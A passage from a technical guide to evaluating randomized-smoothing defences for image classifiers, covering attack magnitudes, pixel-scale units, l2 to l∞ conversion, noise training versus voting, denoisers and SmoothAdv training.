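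A large attack magnitude can change the digit itself. In MNIST, turning k pixels from black to white is a change of length √k, so a magnitude of 2 allows 4 such pixels and a magnitude of 5 allows 25, enough for a bar 12 pixels long and 2 pixels wide. Drawing that bar across the top of a 1 makes a passable 7. If the classifier then outputs 7, the test counts this as a mistake, although a person would also read the digit as a 7.

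Accuracy at ε = 5 therefore mixes real failures with images whose correct label has arguably changed. It is still useful for checking that the attack works, but a poor choice for the main result. Magnitudes from 1.5 to 2.5 allow only 2 to 6 fully changed pixels, so they rarely cause this problem.

### Larger photographs

The per-pixel table suggests that ImageNet needs much larger magnitudes than CIFAR-10. At ε = 2, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, an ImageNet attack changes each pixel value by little more than one grey level.

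Cohen and colleagues discuss this effect of resolution. Enlarging a 56 × 56 picture to 224 × 224 by copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block makes every perturbation four times as long. A certified radius of 0.5 on the small picture is equivalent to 2.0 on the large one, so certifying a fixed radius is "less impressive" at high resolution. However, the larger picture also tolerates more noise, because averaging each 4 × 4 block reduces the noise by a factor of four. The defender can therefore use four times the σ and certify four times the radius.

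ImageNet pictures are seven times as wide as CIFAR-10 pictures. If they were simply enlarged versions, a CIFAR-10 test at ε = 2 would correspond to an ImageNet test at ε = 14. The certified accuracies of published models show nothing like a sevenfold difference:

| Models | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 17% at radius 1.25 | 19% at radius 2.0 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 10% at radius 1.75 | 9% at radius 3.5 |
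| Salman and colleagues | 16% at radius 2.25 | 17% at radius 3.5 |

The radii at which the models reach similar certified accuracies differ between the two datasets by a factor of 1.6 to 2. This is partly because the models use noise levels of at most 1.0 on both datasets, so the ImageNet models don't use seven times the noise. ImageNet is also a harder task, with 1,000 classes, and its images contain fine detail that an enlarged thumbnail would lack.

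For models like these, it is reasonable to start with ImageNet magnitudes about twice those for CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues did this in training, with largest magnitudes of 2 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Gao and colleagues stopped at 2 on ImageNet, which leaves out radii at which some models still have certificates.

### The same number in different units

Every comparison so far assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. Cohen et al. and Salman et al. both measure distances on that scale, as you can see from their conversions into grey levels. They perturb each image before standardising it (subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation).

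Gao and colleagues are less clear, because they don't state the scale of ε. They describe standardising the images when preparing each dataset, which, taken literally, would mean that the attack acts on standardised images. But they largely reuse Cohen and colleagues' smoothing code, and on ImageNet they use the same pre-trained models, which expect noise on the original scale. So ε is more likely to be on the original scale, at least for ImageNet.

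The difference is large. For ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the two readings give:

| | ε on the original scale | ε on the standardised scale |
|---|---|---|
| Length on the original scale | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Largest change to a single pixel value | 128 levels | 26 levels |
| Root-mean-square change | 2.3 levels | 0.5 levels |
| Certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.25 model at that length | 42% | between 61% and 77% |

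On the first reading, an attack at ε = 0.5 might bring that model's accuracy down to 42%. On the second, no such attack could push it much below 61%, provided PREDICT used enough votes. A reader who assumed the wrong scale could conclude that the model was robust when the attack was weak.

The MNIST magnitudes would shrink too. Multiplying 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 5 by the standard deviation of 0.3081 gives 0.46, 0.62, 0.77 and 1.54. All four would then be less than half the mean distance of 3.3 that Mehra and colleagues measured at σ = 0.25, and ε = 5 would no longer be large enough to redraw a digit.

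The same question applies to the noise level. If a paper adds noise after standardising, its σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 is only about 0.05 on the original scale. When a paper doesn't make the scale clear, its natural accuracy can help identify it, because a model smoothed with so little noise should score well above the 77% that Cohen and colleagues report at σ = 0.25. Comparisons within a paper are valid if σ, ε and the certified radius are all on the same scale. The error arises when someone compares an ε from one paper with a certificate from another that uses a different scale.

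### Converting between l2 and l∞

Many robustness papers limit the change to each pixel value separately and report magnitudes such as 2/255 in the l∞ norm. If none of an image's d pixel values changes by more than a, the perturbation's l2 norm is at most a√d. An l2 certificate of radius R therefore also covers every l∞ perturbation up to R/√d.

For CIFAR-10, a limit of 2/255 converts to an l2 radius of

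(2/255) × √3072 ≈ 0.435

Salman and colleagues used this conversion to compare their models with defences designed for the l∞ norm. Their best model at l2 radius 0.435 had a certified accuracy of 68.2%, and therefore at least 68.2% at l∞ radius 2/255. The best earlier l∞ result they list was 63.8%. On ImageNet they made the same comparison at l∞ radius 1/255, which corresponds to an l2 radius of about 1.5 for 224 × 224 images.

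The conversion works for certificates because the l2 ball of radius 0.435 contains every perturbation within the l∞ limit of 2/255. The ball also contains many perturbations that exceed this limit. For example, an l2 attacker who changes only one pixel value can change it by 111 levels, while the l∞ limit allows 2. A successful l2 attack at 0.435 therefore doesn't show that the model fails at l∞ radius 2/255. But any successful perturbation within the l∞ limit is also a valid counterexample at l2 radius 0.435, so accuracy under an l∞ attack at 2/255 is an upper bound on l2 robustness at 0.435, though probably a loose one.

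The same number can describe very different tests in l2 and l∞. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports certified accuracy at l2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15 but uses l∞ attack budgets of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and warns that the two are not equivalent. The attacker controls 14 to 27 traffic features, depending on the dataset, so an l∞ budget of 0.05 allows a perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 0.19 for 14 features and 0.26 for 27.

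At σ = 0.25, the paper reports certified accuracy both at l2 radius 0.05 and at the properly converted radius:

| Dataset and language model | At l2 radius 0.05 | At the l2 radius that covers an l∞ budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | 68% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B | 82% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |

Using the same number for the certified radius and the attack magnitude, without converting between them, would overstate the protection by 7 to 17 points in three of the four cases. The paper therefore treats its comparison of certificates with measured attacks as a consistency check, which cannot replace certification. Skipping the conversion would cause a far larger error for images, because the conversion factor √d is about 4 to 5 for these traffic features, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

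### A procedure for choosing magnitudes

1. **Fix the units.** Put the standardising step inside the network, so that the noise, the attack and the certificate all use pixel values from 0 to 1. As a test, change one pixel value from 0 to 1 and confirm that the code reports a length of exactly 1.

2. **Run CERTIFY first and choose two or three magnitudes inside the certified range.** For Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at σ = 0.25, these could be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy at the same radii then bracket the true robust accuracy. Starting too high loses this information. The smallest MNIST magnitude in Gao and colleagues' tests, 1.5, is already beyond the largest radius that CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.25 with its usual settings.

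3. **Measure the distance needed to fool the model on a small sample.** About 100 images spread over all the classes should be enough for a first estimate. If a quarter of them fail by 1.0, half by 1.6 and three quarters by 2.4, the final test should include magnitudes near all three values. The largest magnitude should bring accuracy close to zero, unless the correct labels stop making sense first, as they can for MNIST at 5.

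4. **Include a magnitude that other papers use.** On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the natural choice is 0.5, the radius at which both Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues give their headline ImageNet results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attacked models, also adopted 0.5 for its l2 tests on CIFAR-10, although anyone submitting a model should check its current rules. For a comparison with l∞ certificates at 2/255, add 0.435.

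5. **Use the same magnitudes for every model in the comparison.** Models with larger σ or SmoothAdv training may remain robust at greater distances, so the range has to suit the strongest model as well as the weakest. Salman and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 models still have 16% certified accuracy at radius 2.25, and a test that stopped at 2 would end inside their certified range.

6. **Report the whole curve.** Plot accuracy under attack against ε, starting with natural accuracy at ε = 0, and draw certified accuracy on the same axes. A reasonable set for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. For MNIST, steps of 0.5 from 0 to 4, with 5 as a final check, would cover the range where Mehra and colleagues' models failed.

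Testing eight magnitudes need not take too much computation. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' graphics card, testing 500 CIFAR-10 images at all eight takes about 18 hours with 100,000 votes per image. It takes far less time if most images need only 1,000 votes.

A mean distance takes less space to report than a curve, but models with the same mean can differ greatly in accuracy at a given ε. Suppose one model fails on every image at a distance of 2.0, while another fails on half the images at 0.5 and on the other half at 3.5. Both have a mean distance of 2.0. At ε = 1, the first model's accuracy is 100% and the second's is 50%. At ε = 3, the first model's accuracy is 0%, while the second's is still 50%.

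## Comparing models trained with and without Gaussian noise

After choosing the attack magnitudes, an evaluator can measure how much of a smoothed classifier's robustness comes from noise training and how much from the vote. Either step works without the other, so there are four models to compare:

| | Used without a vote | Used with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on clean images** | Ordinary network | Smoothing alone |
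| **Trained on noisy images** | Noise training alone | Noise training and smoothing |

Gao and colleagues ran this comparison on four datasets. Their plots show the ordinary network as the point at σ = 0 and the other three models as curves over a range of noise levels.

### The experiment

They used a different network for each dataset:

| Dataset | Network | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
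| MNIST | Convolutional, 4 layers | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual, 110 layers | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB | Residual, 20 layers | 39,209 | 12,630 |
| ImageNet | Residual, 50 layers | 1,232,167 | 49,000 |

The smoothed classifiers label each image using 10,000 prediction votes and α = 0.001. SmoothAdv attacks them with 20 steps, at the magnitudes given in the previous section. Base PGD attacks the noise-trained networks that are used without voting. For ImageNet, Gao and colleagues took the noise-trained networks from Cohen and colleagues, who report ImageNet results at only three noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0).

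The results are published only as curves, so any value read from them is approximate. Readers can still compare the shapes of the curves and the order in which they fall. The plot that compares training with and without noise shows only one attack magnitude per dataset.

### Smoothing without noise training

At σ = 0, training with and without noise gives the same scores, because no noise is added during training or voting. As σ rises, both smoothed models eventually lose accuracy steeply, but the model trained on clean images does so at a lower σ. Gao and colleagues observe that the clean-trained model's natural accuracy falls just as smoothing begins to provide useful accuracy under attack. No noise level therefore works well for this model, because attacks still succeed when σ is small, and it already mislabels many unaltered images when σ is larger.

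Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, give exact figures for a similar comparison. (Two of them had also worked on SmoothAdv.) They measured certified accuracy instead of running attacks. Each cell shows the certified accuracy, followed by the same model's natural accuracy in brackets:

| Training | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.25 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
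|---|---|---|---|---|
| With noise | 59% (77%) | 45% (77%) | 62% (70%) | 52% (70%) |
| Without noise | 7% (10%) | 3% (9%) | 32% (49%) | 4% (12%) |

These figures are enough to show which of the listed models is more robust without attacking them. A model's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, it is therefore between 7% and 10% for the model trained without noise and between 59% and 77% for the noise-trained model. The ranges don't overlap in any of the four columns, so no attack at these magnitudes could reverse the ranking. However, each cell uses the noise level σ with the best certified accuracy at that radius, so the comparison doesn't cover every σ.

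The ImageNet row also shows that a network trained without noise can fail suddenly as the noise increases. The model with 12% natural accuracy still certifies 2% of images at radius 0.75. With the paper's default of 10,000 samples, CERTIFY can't return a radius above 3.2σ, so this model's σ must be at least 0.23. The model with 49% natural accuracy must therefore use less noise, probably σ = 0.12, the lowest level in the paper. If so, roughly doubling the noise from 0.12 to 0.25 lowered natural accuracy by 37 points.

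### Why the votes go wrong before any attack

A smoothed classifier runs its network only on noisy copies of the original image. Cohen and colleagues point out that when σ is moderately high, the sets of natural and noisy images hardly overlap. Training only on clean images gives the network no examples like the copies it must label for the vote, so it can mislabel most of them even without an attack.

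The distances involved are large. On CIFAR-10, each pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, so two unrelated photographs are typically about

√(2 × 3,072 × 0.2²) ≈ 15.7

apart. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 13.9, which moves a copy almost as far from its original as an unrelated photograph would be.

The noisy image still contains the information needed to label it. The noise points in a random direction, nearly perpendicular to the line from the original to any other photograph, so a noisy copy at σ = 0.25 is about 13.9 from its original and about 21 from an unrelated image. Someone who had both photographs could easily tell which one the copy came from. A network can learn to label noisy copies, but only if it is trained on them.

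A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would have 10% natural accuracy and 10% certified accuracy at radius 0.25. The measured values are close to these, at 10% and 7% respectively. A plausible explanation is that the network treats every noisy copy as the same kind of texture and gives nearly all of them one or two labels.

The noise level used in training also matters. Cohen and colleagues fixed the noise in the vote at σ = 0.5 and trained base classifiers at various noise levels. Certified accuracy was lower when the two levels differed, and training with too little noise seemed to be worse than training with too much. This makes sense because a network that can classify images at σ = 1 must have relied on coarse features that are still visible at 0.5, while one trained at 0.25, or in the extreme case without noise, may depend on details that the stronger noise hides.

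A noise-trained model therefore represents noise training fairly only when its training σ matches the σ used for smoothing. If one network trained at σ = 0.25 supplies the votes at every noise level, its curve will fall early, partly because of the mismatch.

### Separating natural loss from attack loss

A model that labels few images correctly has few correct labels for an attack to change. Comparing only the fall in accuracy under attack can therefore make the worse model look better. The following numbers are invented to show this:

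| | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 30% | 75% |
| Accuracy under attack | 25% | 50% |
| Wrong before the attack | 70% | 25% |
| Made wrong by the attack | 5% | 25% |

The attack lowers the first model's accuracy by 5 points and the second's by 25. The first model's drop is smaller because noise had already removed most of its accuracy before the attack began. The second model is still right twice as often under attack, so it is the better choice whether or not an attack is expected.

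Even if we divide by natural accuracy, the worse model still appears more robust, because the attack changes 17% of its correct labels (5 out of 30) and 33% of the better model's (25 out of 75).

The CIFAR-10 figures from Salman, Sun and colleagues show that comparing drops in accuracy is also misleading when certified accuracy is used in place of accuracy under attack. From natural accuracy to certified accuracy at radius 0.25, the model trained without noise drops by 3 points and the noise-trained model by 18. Judged only by these drops, the model trained without noise would look better, even though it does no better than guessing.

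A paper should therefore report both natural accuracy and accuracy under attack for every model. The difference between them shows whether a model's errors come from the noise or from the attacker, but it shouldn't be used to rank models whose natural accuracies differ.

To isolate the effect of the attack, one can also compare the models only on images that both label correctly without it. Suppose that in the invented example these make up 28% of the test images, and that under attack the first model still labels 24% of the test images correctly and the second 26%. The noise-trained model is then slightly more robust on these images, although its overall drop is five times as large. Most of its extra losses come from harder images that the other model mislabels even without the attack. This comparison leaves out most of the test set, so it can only supplement the two main figures.

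### Noise training without a vote

Gao and colleagues found that noise training alone gave about as much robustness as noise training with smoothing, especially at relatively small noise levels. In two of their plots, the accuracy curves with and without smoothing almost overlap at both small and large σ. A third plot shows a similar but weaker pattern.

Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because as σ approaches zero, noise training becomes ordinary training and the vote becomes a single prediction, so both models become the same network. Overlap at a very small σ may only mean that neither noise training nor voting has had much effect. At a very large σ, both models may have lost so much natural accuracy that they can't differ much. The useful evidence comes from values of σ between these extremes, where accuracy under attack is well above that of the ordinary network and natural accuracy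 is still high.

Noise training may help even without the vote. If the boundary near an image is roughly flat, a network that labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly must have its boundary at least 1.28σ from the image, by the earlier calculation for linear classifiers. With σ = 0.25, that is at least 0.32. Adding the vote would not change a linear classifier's predictions.

Training with Gaussian noise does not guarantee that the network itself is robust to attack. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, nearly all noisy copies lie between about 26 and 29 from the image, while the attacker searches within a distance of 1. The network could label the noisy copies correctly and still mislabel a small region near the image. Noise training therefore produces robustness only because networks tend to generalize from distant noisy copies to nearby ones. Experiments can show that this happens, but the certificate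 does not guarantee it, because it covers only the vote over noisy copies.

#### The invariance argument

Here, a network is invariant to noise if adding the noise doesn't change the label it predicts. Training with Gaussian noise rewards this invariance and makes the majority vote over noisy copies accurate. As the network becomes more invariant, its label for the original image matches the majority label more often, so the vote has less to correct.

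An evaluator can check how much voting changes accuracy by labeling each image in one attacked set twice, once with the network alone and once by vote. If the two labels agree on 98% of the images, counting abstentions as disagreements, the accuracies on that set can differ by at most 2 percentage points. SmoothAdv and base PGD produce different images, so agreement on one attack's images doesn't guarantee agreement on the other's.

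*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness in defences is often unnecessary for robustness and can help an attacker who is allowed to try repeatedly. It recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, both in use and in testing.

That recommendation suits a defence that classifies a single randomly altered copy of an image better than one that takes a vote over 10,000 copies, because the vote's result rarely changes except close to the boundary. Dropping the vote also means giving up the certificate, which is the main reason to use smoothing. Someone who needs only resistance to known attacks, though, can use noise training alone, which needs one run of the network per image instead of thousands.

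#### Different attacks on the two models

The overlap in Gao and colleagues' plots is hard to interpret because the models face different attacks. Each attack targets the right classifier, but the two may not be equally strong. The setup description omits SmoothAdv's step size and number of noise samples m, and the earlier CIFAR-10 tests showed that SmoothAdv is weaker than base PGD when m = 1.

If SmoothAdv used too few noise samples (m), the smoothed models' accuracies under attack are too high, and noise training alone might be at least as robust as the full method. If 20 steps of PGD on the base network without restarts got stuck on its uneven loss, the unsmoothed network's accuracy is too high, and the vote contributes more than the curves suggest. Which error is larger can't be determined from the published settings.

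The comparison between training with and without noise is less affected by this problem, because both models use the vote and face the same attack. Its main result also depends mostly on natural accuracy, which is measured without an attack, so it is the stronger of the two findings.

### The critical noise threshold

Gao and colleagues offer a theorem about why noise costs accuracy. It doesn't describe a neural network directly. It describes a simpler classifier that stores the training images and lets all of them vote on each new image x. A training image x′ has a weight that shrinks with its distance from x, and each label y gets the score

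score(y) = sum of n_σ(x − x′) over all training images x′ with label y

where n_σ is the density of the noise. The label with the highest score wins. With Gaussian noise, this means that a training image at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

This score is a reasonable stand-in for noise training. Given only a noisy copy of a randomly chosen training image, it identifies the label most likely to be correct. A network that learned the noisy training set perfectly, with unlimited noise draws, would give the same answer.

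The theorem considers a set of at least three training images for which the original network could produce any combination of labels. It states that there is a threshold noise level ϑ:

- If σ is below ϑ, the stand-in can still reproduce every combination of labels on the training images.
- If σ is above ϑ, there is at least one combination that it can't reproduce.

Suppose three training points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with the labels plus, minus and plus. When the classifier is evaluated at the middle point, that point has weight 1 and its two neighbours have a combined weight of 2exp(−1/(2σ²)). With σ = 0.5 the combined weight is 0.27, so the classifier labels the middle point correctly. With σ = 1 it is 1.21, so the classifier mislabels the middle point, even though it was trained on it. The two weights are equal at σ ≈ 0.85, which is ϑ for these points.

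Gao and colleagues suggest that crossing the threshold, which leaves fewer combinations available, may let the classifier learn from fewer training examples and should bring its accuracy on test images closer to its accuracy on training images. But it may also remove the correct combination. Their experiments with real labels are consistent with this interpretation. As σ rises, natural accuracy falls, the gap between training and test accuracy narrows, and accuracy under attack first increases and then declines.

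They also trained networks on MNIST digits with randomly assigned labels, for 200 passes through the data, and repeated this 30 times. Without noise, the networks memorised the training set, reaching 100% accuracy on it. Training accuracy fell consistently as noise increased. Test accuracy stayed near 10% because the labels were random. The vote lowered training accuracy further, as expected when neighbouring images have unrelated labels.

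#### What the theorem leaves open

The threshold ϑ depends on the most crowded spot in the training set and on the least favourable labels. Three nearly identical images would bring ϑ close to zero, even if all three show cats and the noise could never cause a mistake on them. We therefore can't tell from ϑ at which σ a real classifier starts to lose accuracy.

A rough calculation for well-separated images errs in the other direction. If each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were 15.7 away from all the others, ϑ would be 15.7/√(2 ln 49,999), or about 3.4. Yet the natural accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed models already falls from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1. Real networks lose accuracy for reasons the stand-in doesn't capture, such as limited capacity and the difficulty of labelling new photographs when noise hides their details.

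The random-label experiment has a similar weakness. A network that fails to memorise noisy images within 200 passes might still fit the labels with more training, because noisy data takes longer to learn. Random labels also give neighbouring images different classes far more often than real labels do, so they exaggerate the harm of blurring neighbours together.

The theorem evaluates the stand-in at the clean training images, without a vote over noisy copies, so it applies only to noise training. Gao and colleagues still use it as a proxy for smoothing because the effect of the vote depends on the unknown distribution the images come from.

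The theorem also concerns only natural accuracy. For attacks, they conjecture that the stand-in's label stays the same for all perturbations within a limit that depends on the training images, the noise and the norm. They offer no proof and no way to calculate the limit. The rise and later fall of accuracy under attack is therefore an experimental observation, and the theorem does not predict where the peak will be.

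### Moving the noise training into a denoiser

The denoisers introduced earlier let someone smooth an already trained classifier without training it on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues compared this approach with training on noisy images.

They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, with one of two goals. The first is to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel, which requires no labels. The second, the stability objective, is to make the classifier give the cleaned image the same label that it gives the original:

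minimise E[cross-entropy(F(D(x + u)), f(x))]

Here D is the denoiser, u is the noise, F gives the classifier's probabilities and f(x) is its label for the clean image. Training changes only the weights of D. The denoisers that worked best for certification were trained on the second goal, either from the start or after training on the first. At σ = 1, these denoisers left strange artefacts in the images but produced larger certificates than denoisers whose output looked better.

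With a stability-trained denoiser, the method is similar to noise training because the system still learns from noisy images with a cross-entropy loss, but the training updates the denoiser rather than the classifier. For CIFAR-10 with one standard denoiser, the full stability training took 9.8 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 0.8 hours for pixel matching.

The results are again certified accuracies, with natural accuracy in brackets:

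| Model | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with noise | 59% (77%) | 45% (77%) | 52% (70%) |
| Denoiser, classifier's gradients available | 56% (72%) | 41% (62%) | 33% (60%) |
| Denoiser, gradients unavailable | 45% (81%) | 20% (68%) | 31% (56%) |
| No noise training and no denoiser | 7% (10%) | 3% (9%) | 4% (12%) |

On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained with access to the classifier's gradients recovers almost all the benefit of noise training. This supports the explanation that the classifier does poorly on noisy images because they differ from its training images. The same classifier's natural accuracy rises from 10% to 72% once its inputs resemble those images. On ImageNet, a large gap between denoising and noise training remains at radius 0.5.

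Without access to the classifier's gradients, the researchers trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers and hoped it would work with the real one. In the first CIFAR-10 column, this method gives the highest natural accuracy, 81%, but its certified accuracy is 14 points below the noise-trained classifier's. Someone choosing by natural accuracy alone would pick the wrong model, as would someone choosing by the drop alone in the invented example.

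They also tried the method on four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 ImageNet pictures and 100 noisy copies of each. Certified accuracy was higher with either type of denoiser than when they smoothed the services directly. The certificates were small because they used so few noisy copies of each picture.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) discusses how images denoised by a diffusion model still differ from clean images. Denoising in many steps is slow and lets errors build up, so the denoised image can differ substantially from the original. This is a milder form of the mismatch that ruins smoothing when the classifier is trained without noise.

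None of these results come from attacks, so they don't show how a denoised classifier would rank under SmoothAdv.

### A fairer version of the experiment

Repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with a few changes could answer the question about the vote. For each dataset, the evaluator would train all the networks with the same architecture and schedule, and match the training noise to the vote's noise at each σ. Several training runs per setting would show how much accuracy varies by chance. Gao and colleagues mention repeated trials only for the random-label test.

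Evaluators should then run both attacks on both noise-trained models and count an image as correct only if the model labels it correctly after each attack. Otherwise, one model might score higher because it was tested with a weaker attack.

Because the models label the same test images, the evaluator should count the images on which they disagree. Suppose that on 500 attacked images, the vote is right on 30 where the network alone is wrong, and wrong on 20 where the network is right. The difference is 10 images, or 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(30 + 20)/500, or 1.4 points. A gap this small on 500 images could easily be due to chance. With the same proportions on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error would be 0.3 points, and a 2-point advantage for the vote would be clear.

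## How attack strength changes the ranking of models

Models can rank differently at a larger attack magnitude ε, because the model that best resists small perturbations may not be the best against large ones. At a fixed ε, a more thorough search for adversarial perturbations can correct a ranking that was wrong because the search was too weak.

### The best noise level at each magnitude

In the SmoothAdv tests by Gao and colleagues, natural accuracy falls as σ increases, while accuracy under attack rises until it approaches natural accuracy and then falls too. They do not state which σ is best at each ε.

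A one-dimensional example shows why too much noise hurts. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line, another class occupies the rest, and the image is at 0. At σ = 0.5, an attacker must move the image by 1.00 to change the vote. The distance falls to 0.93 at σ = 1 and 0.48 at σ = 1.4. At σ = 1.5, more than half of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so the vote is wrong even without an attack. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found a similar pattern in certificates, where the mean certified radius grew with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0 and then declined. The paper attributes this pattern to noise shrinking a class's region.

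For numbers at each magnitude, the best substitute is certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues list it for Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 models, with figures that differ from the original ones by a point or two:

| Noise level σ | Natural accuracy | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | **81%** | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | **60%** | **43%** | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
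| 0.5 | 65% | 55% | 41% | **32%** | **23%** | 15% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 39% | 34% | 28% | 22% | **17%** | **10%** |

The best σ rises from 0.12 to 1.0 as the radius grows. Some of this change comes from the sampling ceiling, which causes the zeros in the table. But the models with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 also change places between radii 0.5 and 0.75, where both are below their ceilings. The σ = 0.25 model leads 43% to 41% at radius 0.5, and the σ = 0.5 model leads 32% to 27% at radius 0.75. Accuracy under attack has no such ceiling, so its best σ probably rises more slowly with ε.

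Certificates alone can prove only half of such a reversal. At radius 0.25, the σ = 0.25 model is certainly more robust than the σ = 1.0 model, because its certified accuracy of 60% exceeds the other's natural accuracy of 47%. At radius 1.25, the σ = 1.0 model has a certified accuracy of 17%. Proving that it is more robust there would require an attack that reduces the σ = 0.25 model's accuracy to below 17%.

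Using the same small m at every noise level can also make the best σ look larger than it is, because the noisiest models probably need the most samples for an accurate gradient.

### Whether the robustness is worth the accuracy

From these curves, Gao and colleagues conclude that smoothing "fails to provide a satisfactory adversarial robustness" before it reduces accuracy on ordinary images too much. They argue this partly on the grounds that accuracy under attack always stays below natural accuracy, which falls steeply. But accuracy under attack can't exceed natural accuracy for any defence, since an attack can only take correct answers away, so this limit can't count against smoothing in particular.

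How much accuracy a smoothed model keeps depends on the radius. The σ = 0.25 model in the table has 75% natural accuracy and 60% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, which many users would call satisfactory. The σ = 1.0 model has 47% natural accuracy and 10% certified accuracy at radius 2.0. The complaint about lost accuracy is fair at the larger radius, and a better attack could only strengthen it.

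The complaint also applies more to noise training than to smoothing itself. Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to train a model at σ = 0.5 that matches the σ = 1.0 model's natural accuracy of 47%. At radius 1.0, its certified accuracy is 34%, compared with 22% for the σ = 1.0 model.

### What SmoothAdv training adds

SmoothAdv training draws m noise patterns for each image, runs a short SmoothAdv attack with those patterns, adds the same patterns to the altered image and trains the network on the resulting copies. The certificate afterwards is the ordinary one from CERTIFY. Salman and colleagues' headline results on CIFAR-10 give the certified accuracy of the best model at each radius:

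| Training | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv training | 73% | 58% | 38% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv training with extra data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 18% |

The extra data is a shrunken version of ImageNet, used for pre-training, and 500,000 unlabelled images. It helps at small radii but hardly at all at large ones.

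The table understates the noise-trained model's result at radius 2.0. The detailed results in the same paper give the σ = 1.0 noise-trained model 10% at that radius, so SmoothAdv training leads by 8 points instead of 11. SmoothAdv training still makes the vote more decisive. Among the σ = 1.0 models, the only ones that can reach that radius, CERTIFY abstained on 29.5% of images for the noise-trained model and 13.2% for the best SmoothAdv-trained one.

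The training magnitude decides where the benefit falls. Salman and colleagues found that a larger ε in training lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. The effect is easy to see in four models with σ = 0.5, trained with four steps of the DDN version of the attack:

| Training ε | Natural accuracy | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% | 57% | 47% | 29% | 9% |
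| 0.5 | 62% | 54% | 48% | 29% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 56% | 50% | 44% | 34% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 47% | 44% | 41% | 34% | 24% |

The models rank in opposite orders at radius 0.25 and radius 1.75. An evaluator who tested only at ε = 0.25 would recommend the first model, and one who tested only at 1.75 would probably recommend the last. The same eightfold increase in training ε had much less effect with PGD instead of DDN. Natural accuracy fell from 65% to 63%, and certified accuracy at 1.75 rose from 7% to 10%. With four PGD steps at ε = 2, each step has length 1.0, which may be too coarse to find the worst perturbations.

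#### Comparison with PGD training

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method attacks the base network with PGD and trains it on the altered images. Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv training with this method and with a variant that adds Gaussian noise to the altered images before training. All the attacks used two steps, and SmoothAdv used one noise sample. After smoothing, the SmoothAdv-trained models had the best certificates overall.

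Plain PGD training gives good accuracy under attack when the network classifies images without a vote, but its certificates are noticeably worse. It could therefore rank high on one measure and low on the other. It has the same mismatch as training on clean images.

The variant with added noise is the closer comparison to SmoothAdv. With a single noise sample, the SmoothAdv loss is the ordinary loss on one noisy copy, so the two methods differ mainly in which image they attack. SmoothAdv alters the noisy copy that the network then trains on, while the variant alters the clean image before noise is added, and that noise may undo much of the attack's effect. SmoothAdv with one sample is a weaker attack than base PGD in testing but produces better models when used in training, so how well an attack breaks finished models is a poor guide to how well it trains them.

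### When a better attack reverses the order

Extra effort can lower one model's accuracy under attack much more than another's. Suppose an evaluator attacks two models at the same ε with increasing effort (the numbers are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 45% | 50% |
| Accuracy under a short attack | 62% | 58% |
| Accuracy under a longer attack | 52% | 56% |
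| Accuracy under the longest attack | 49% | 55% |

Model A leads by 4 points after the short attack, but B leads by 4 points after the longer one. Neither result shows which model is more robust. After the longer attack, A's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 52% and B's from 50% to 56%, so A could still be slightly better. The longest attack lowers A's upper limit to 49%, which is below the 50% proven for B, so no further attack can put A ahead on these images.

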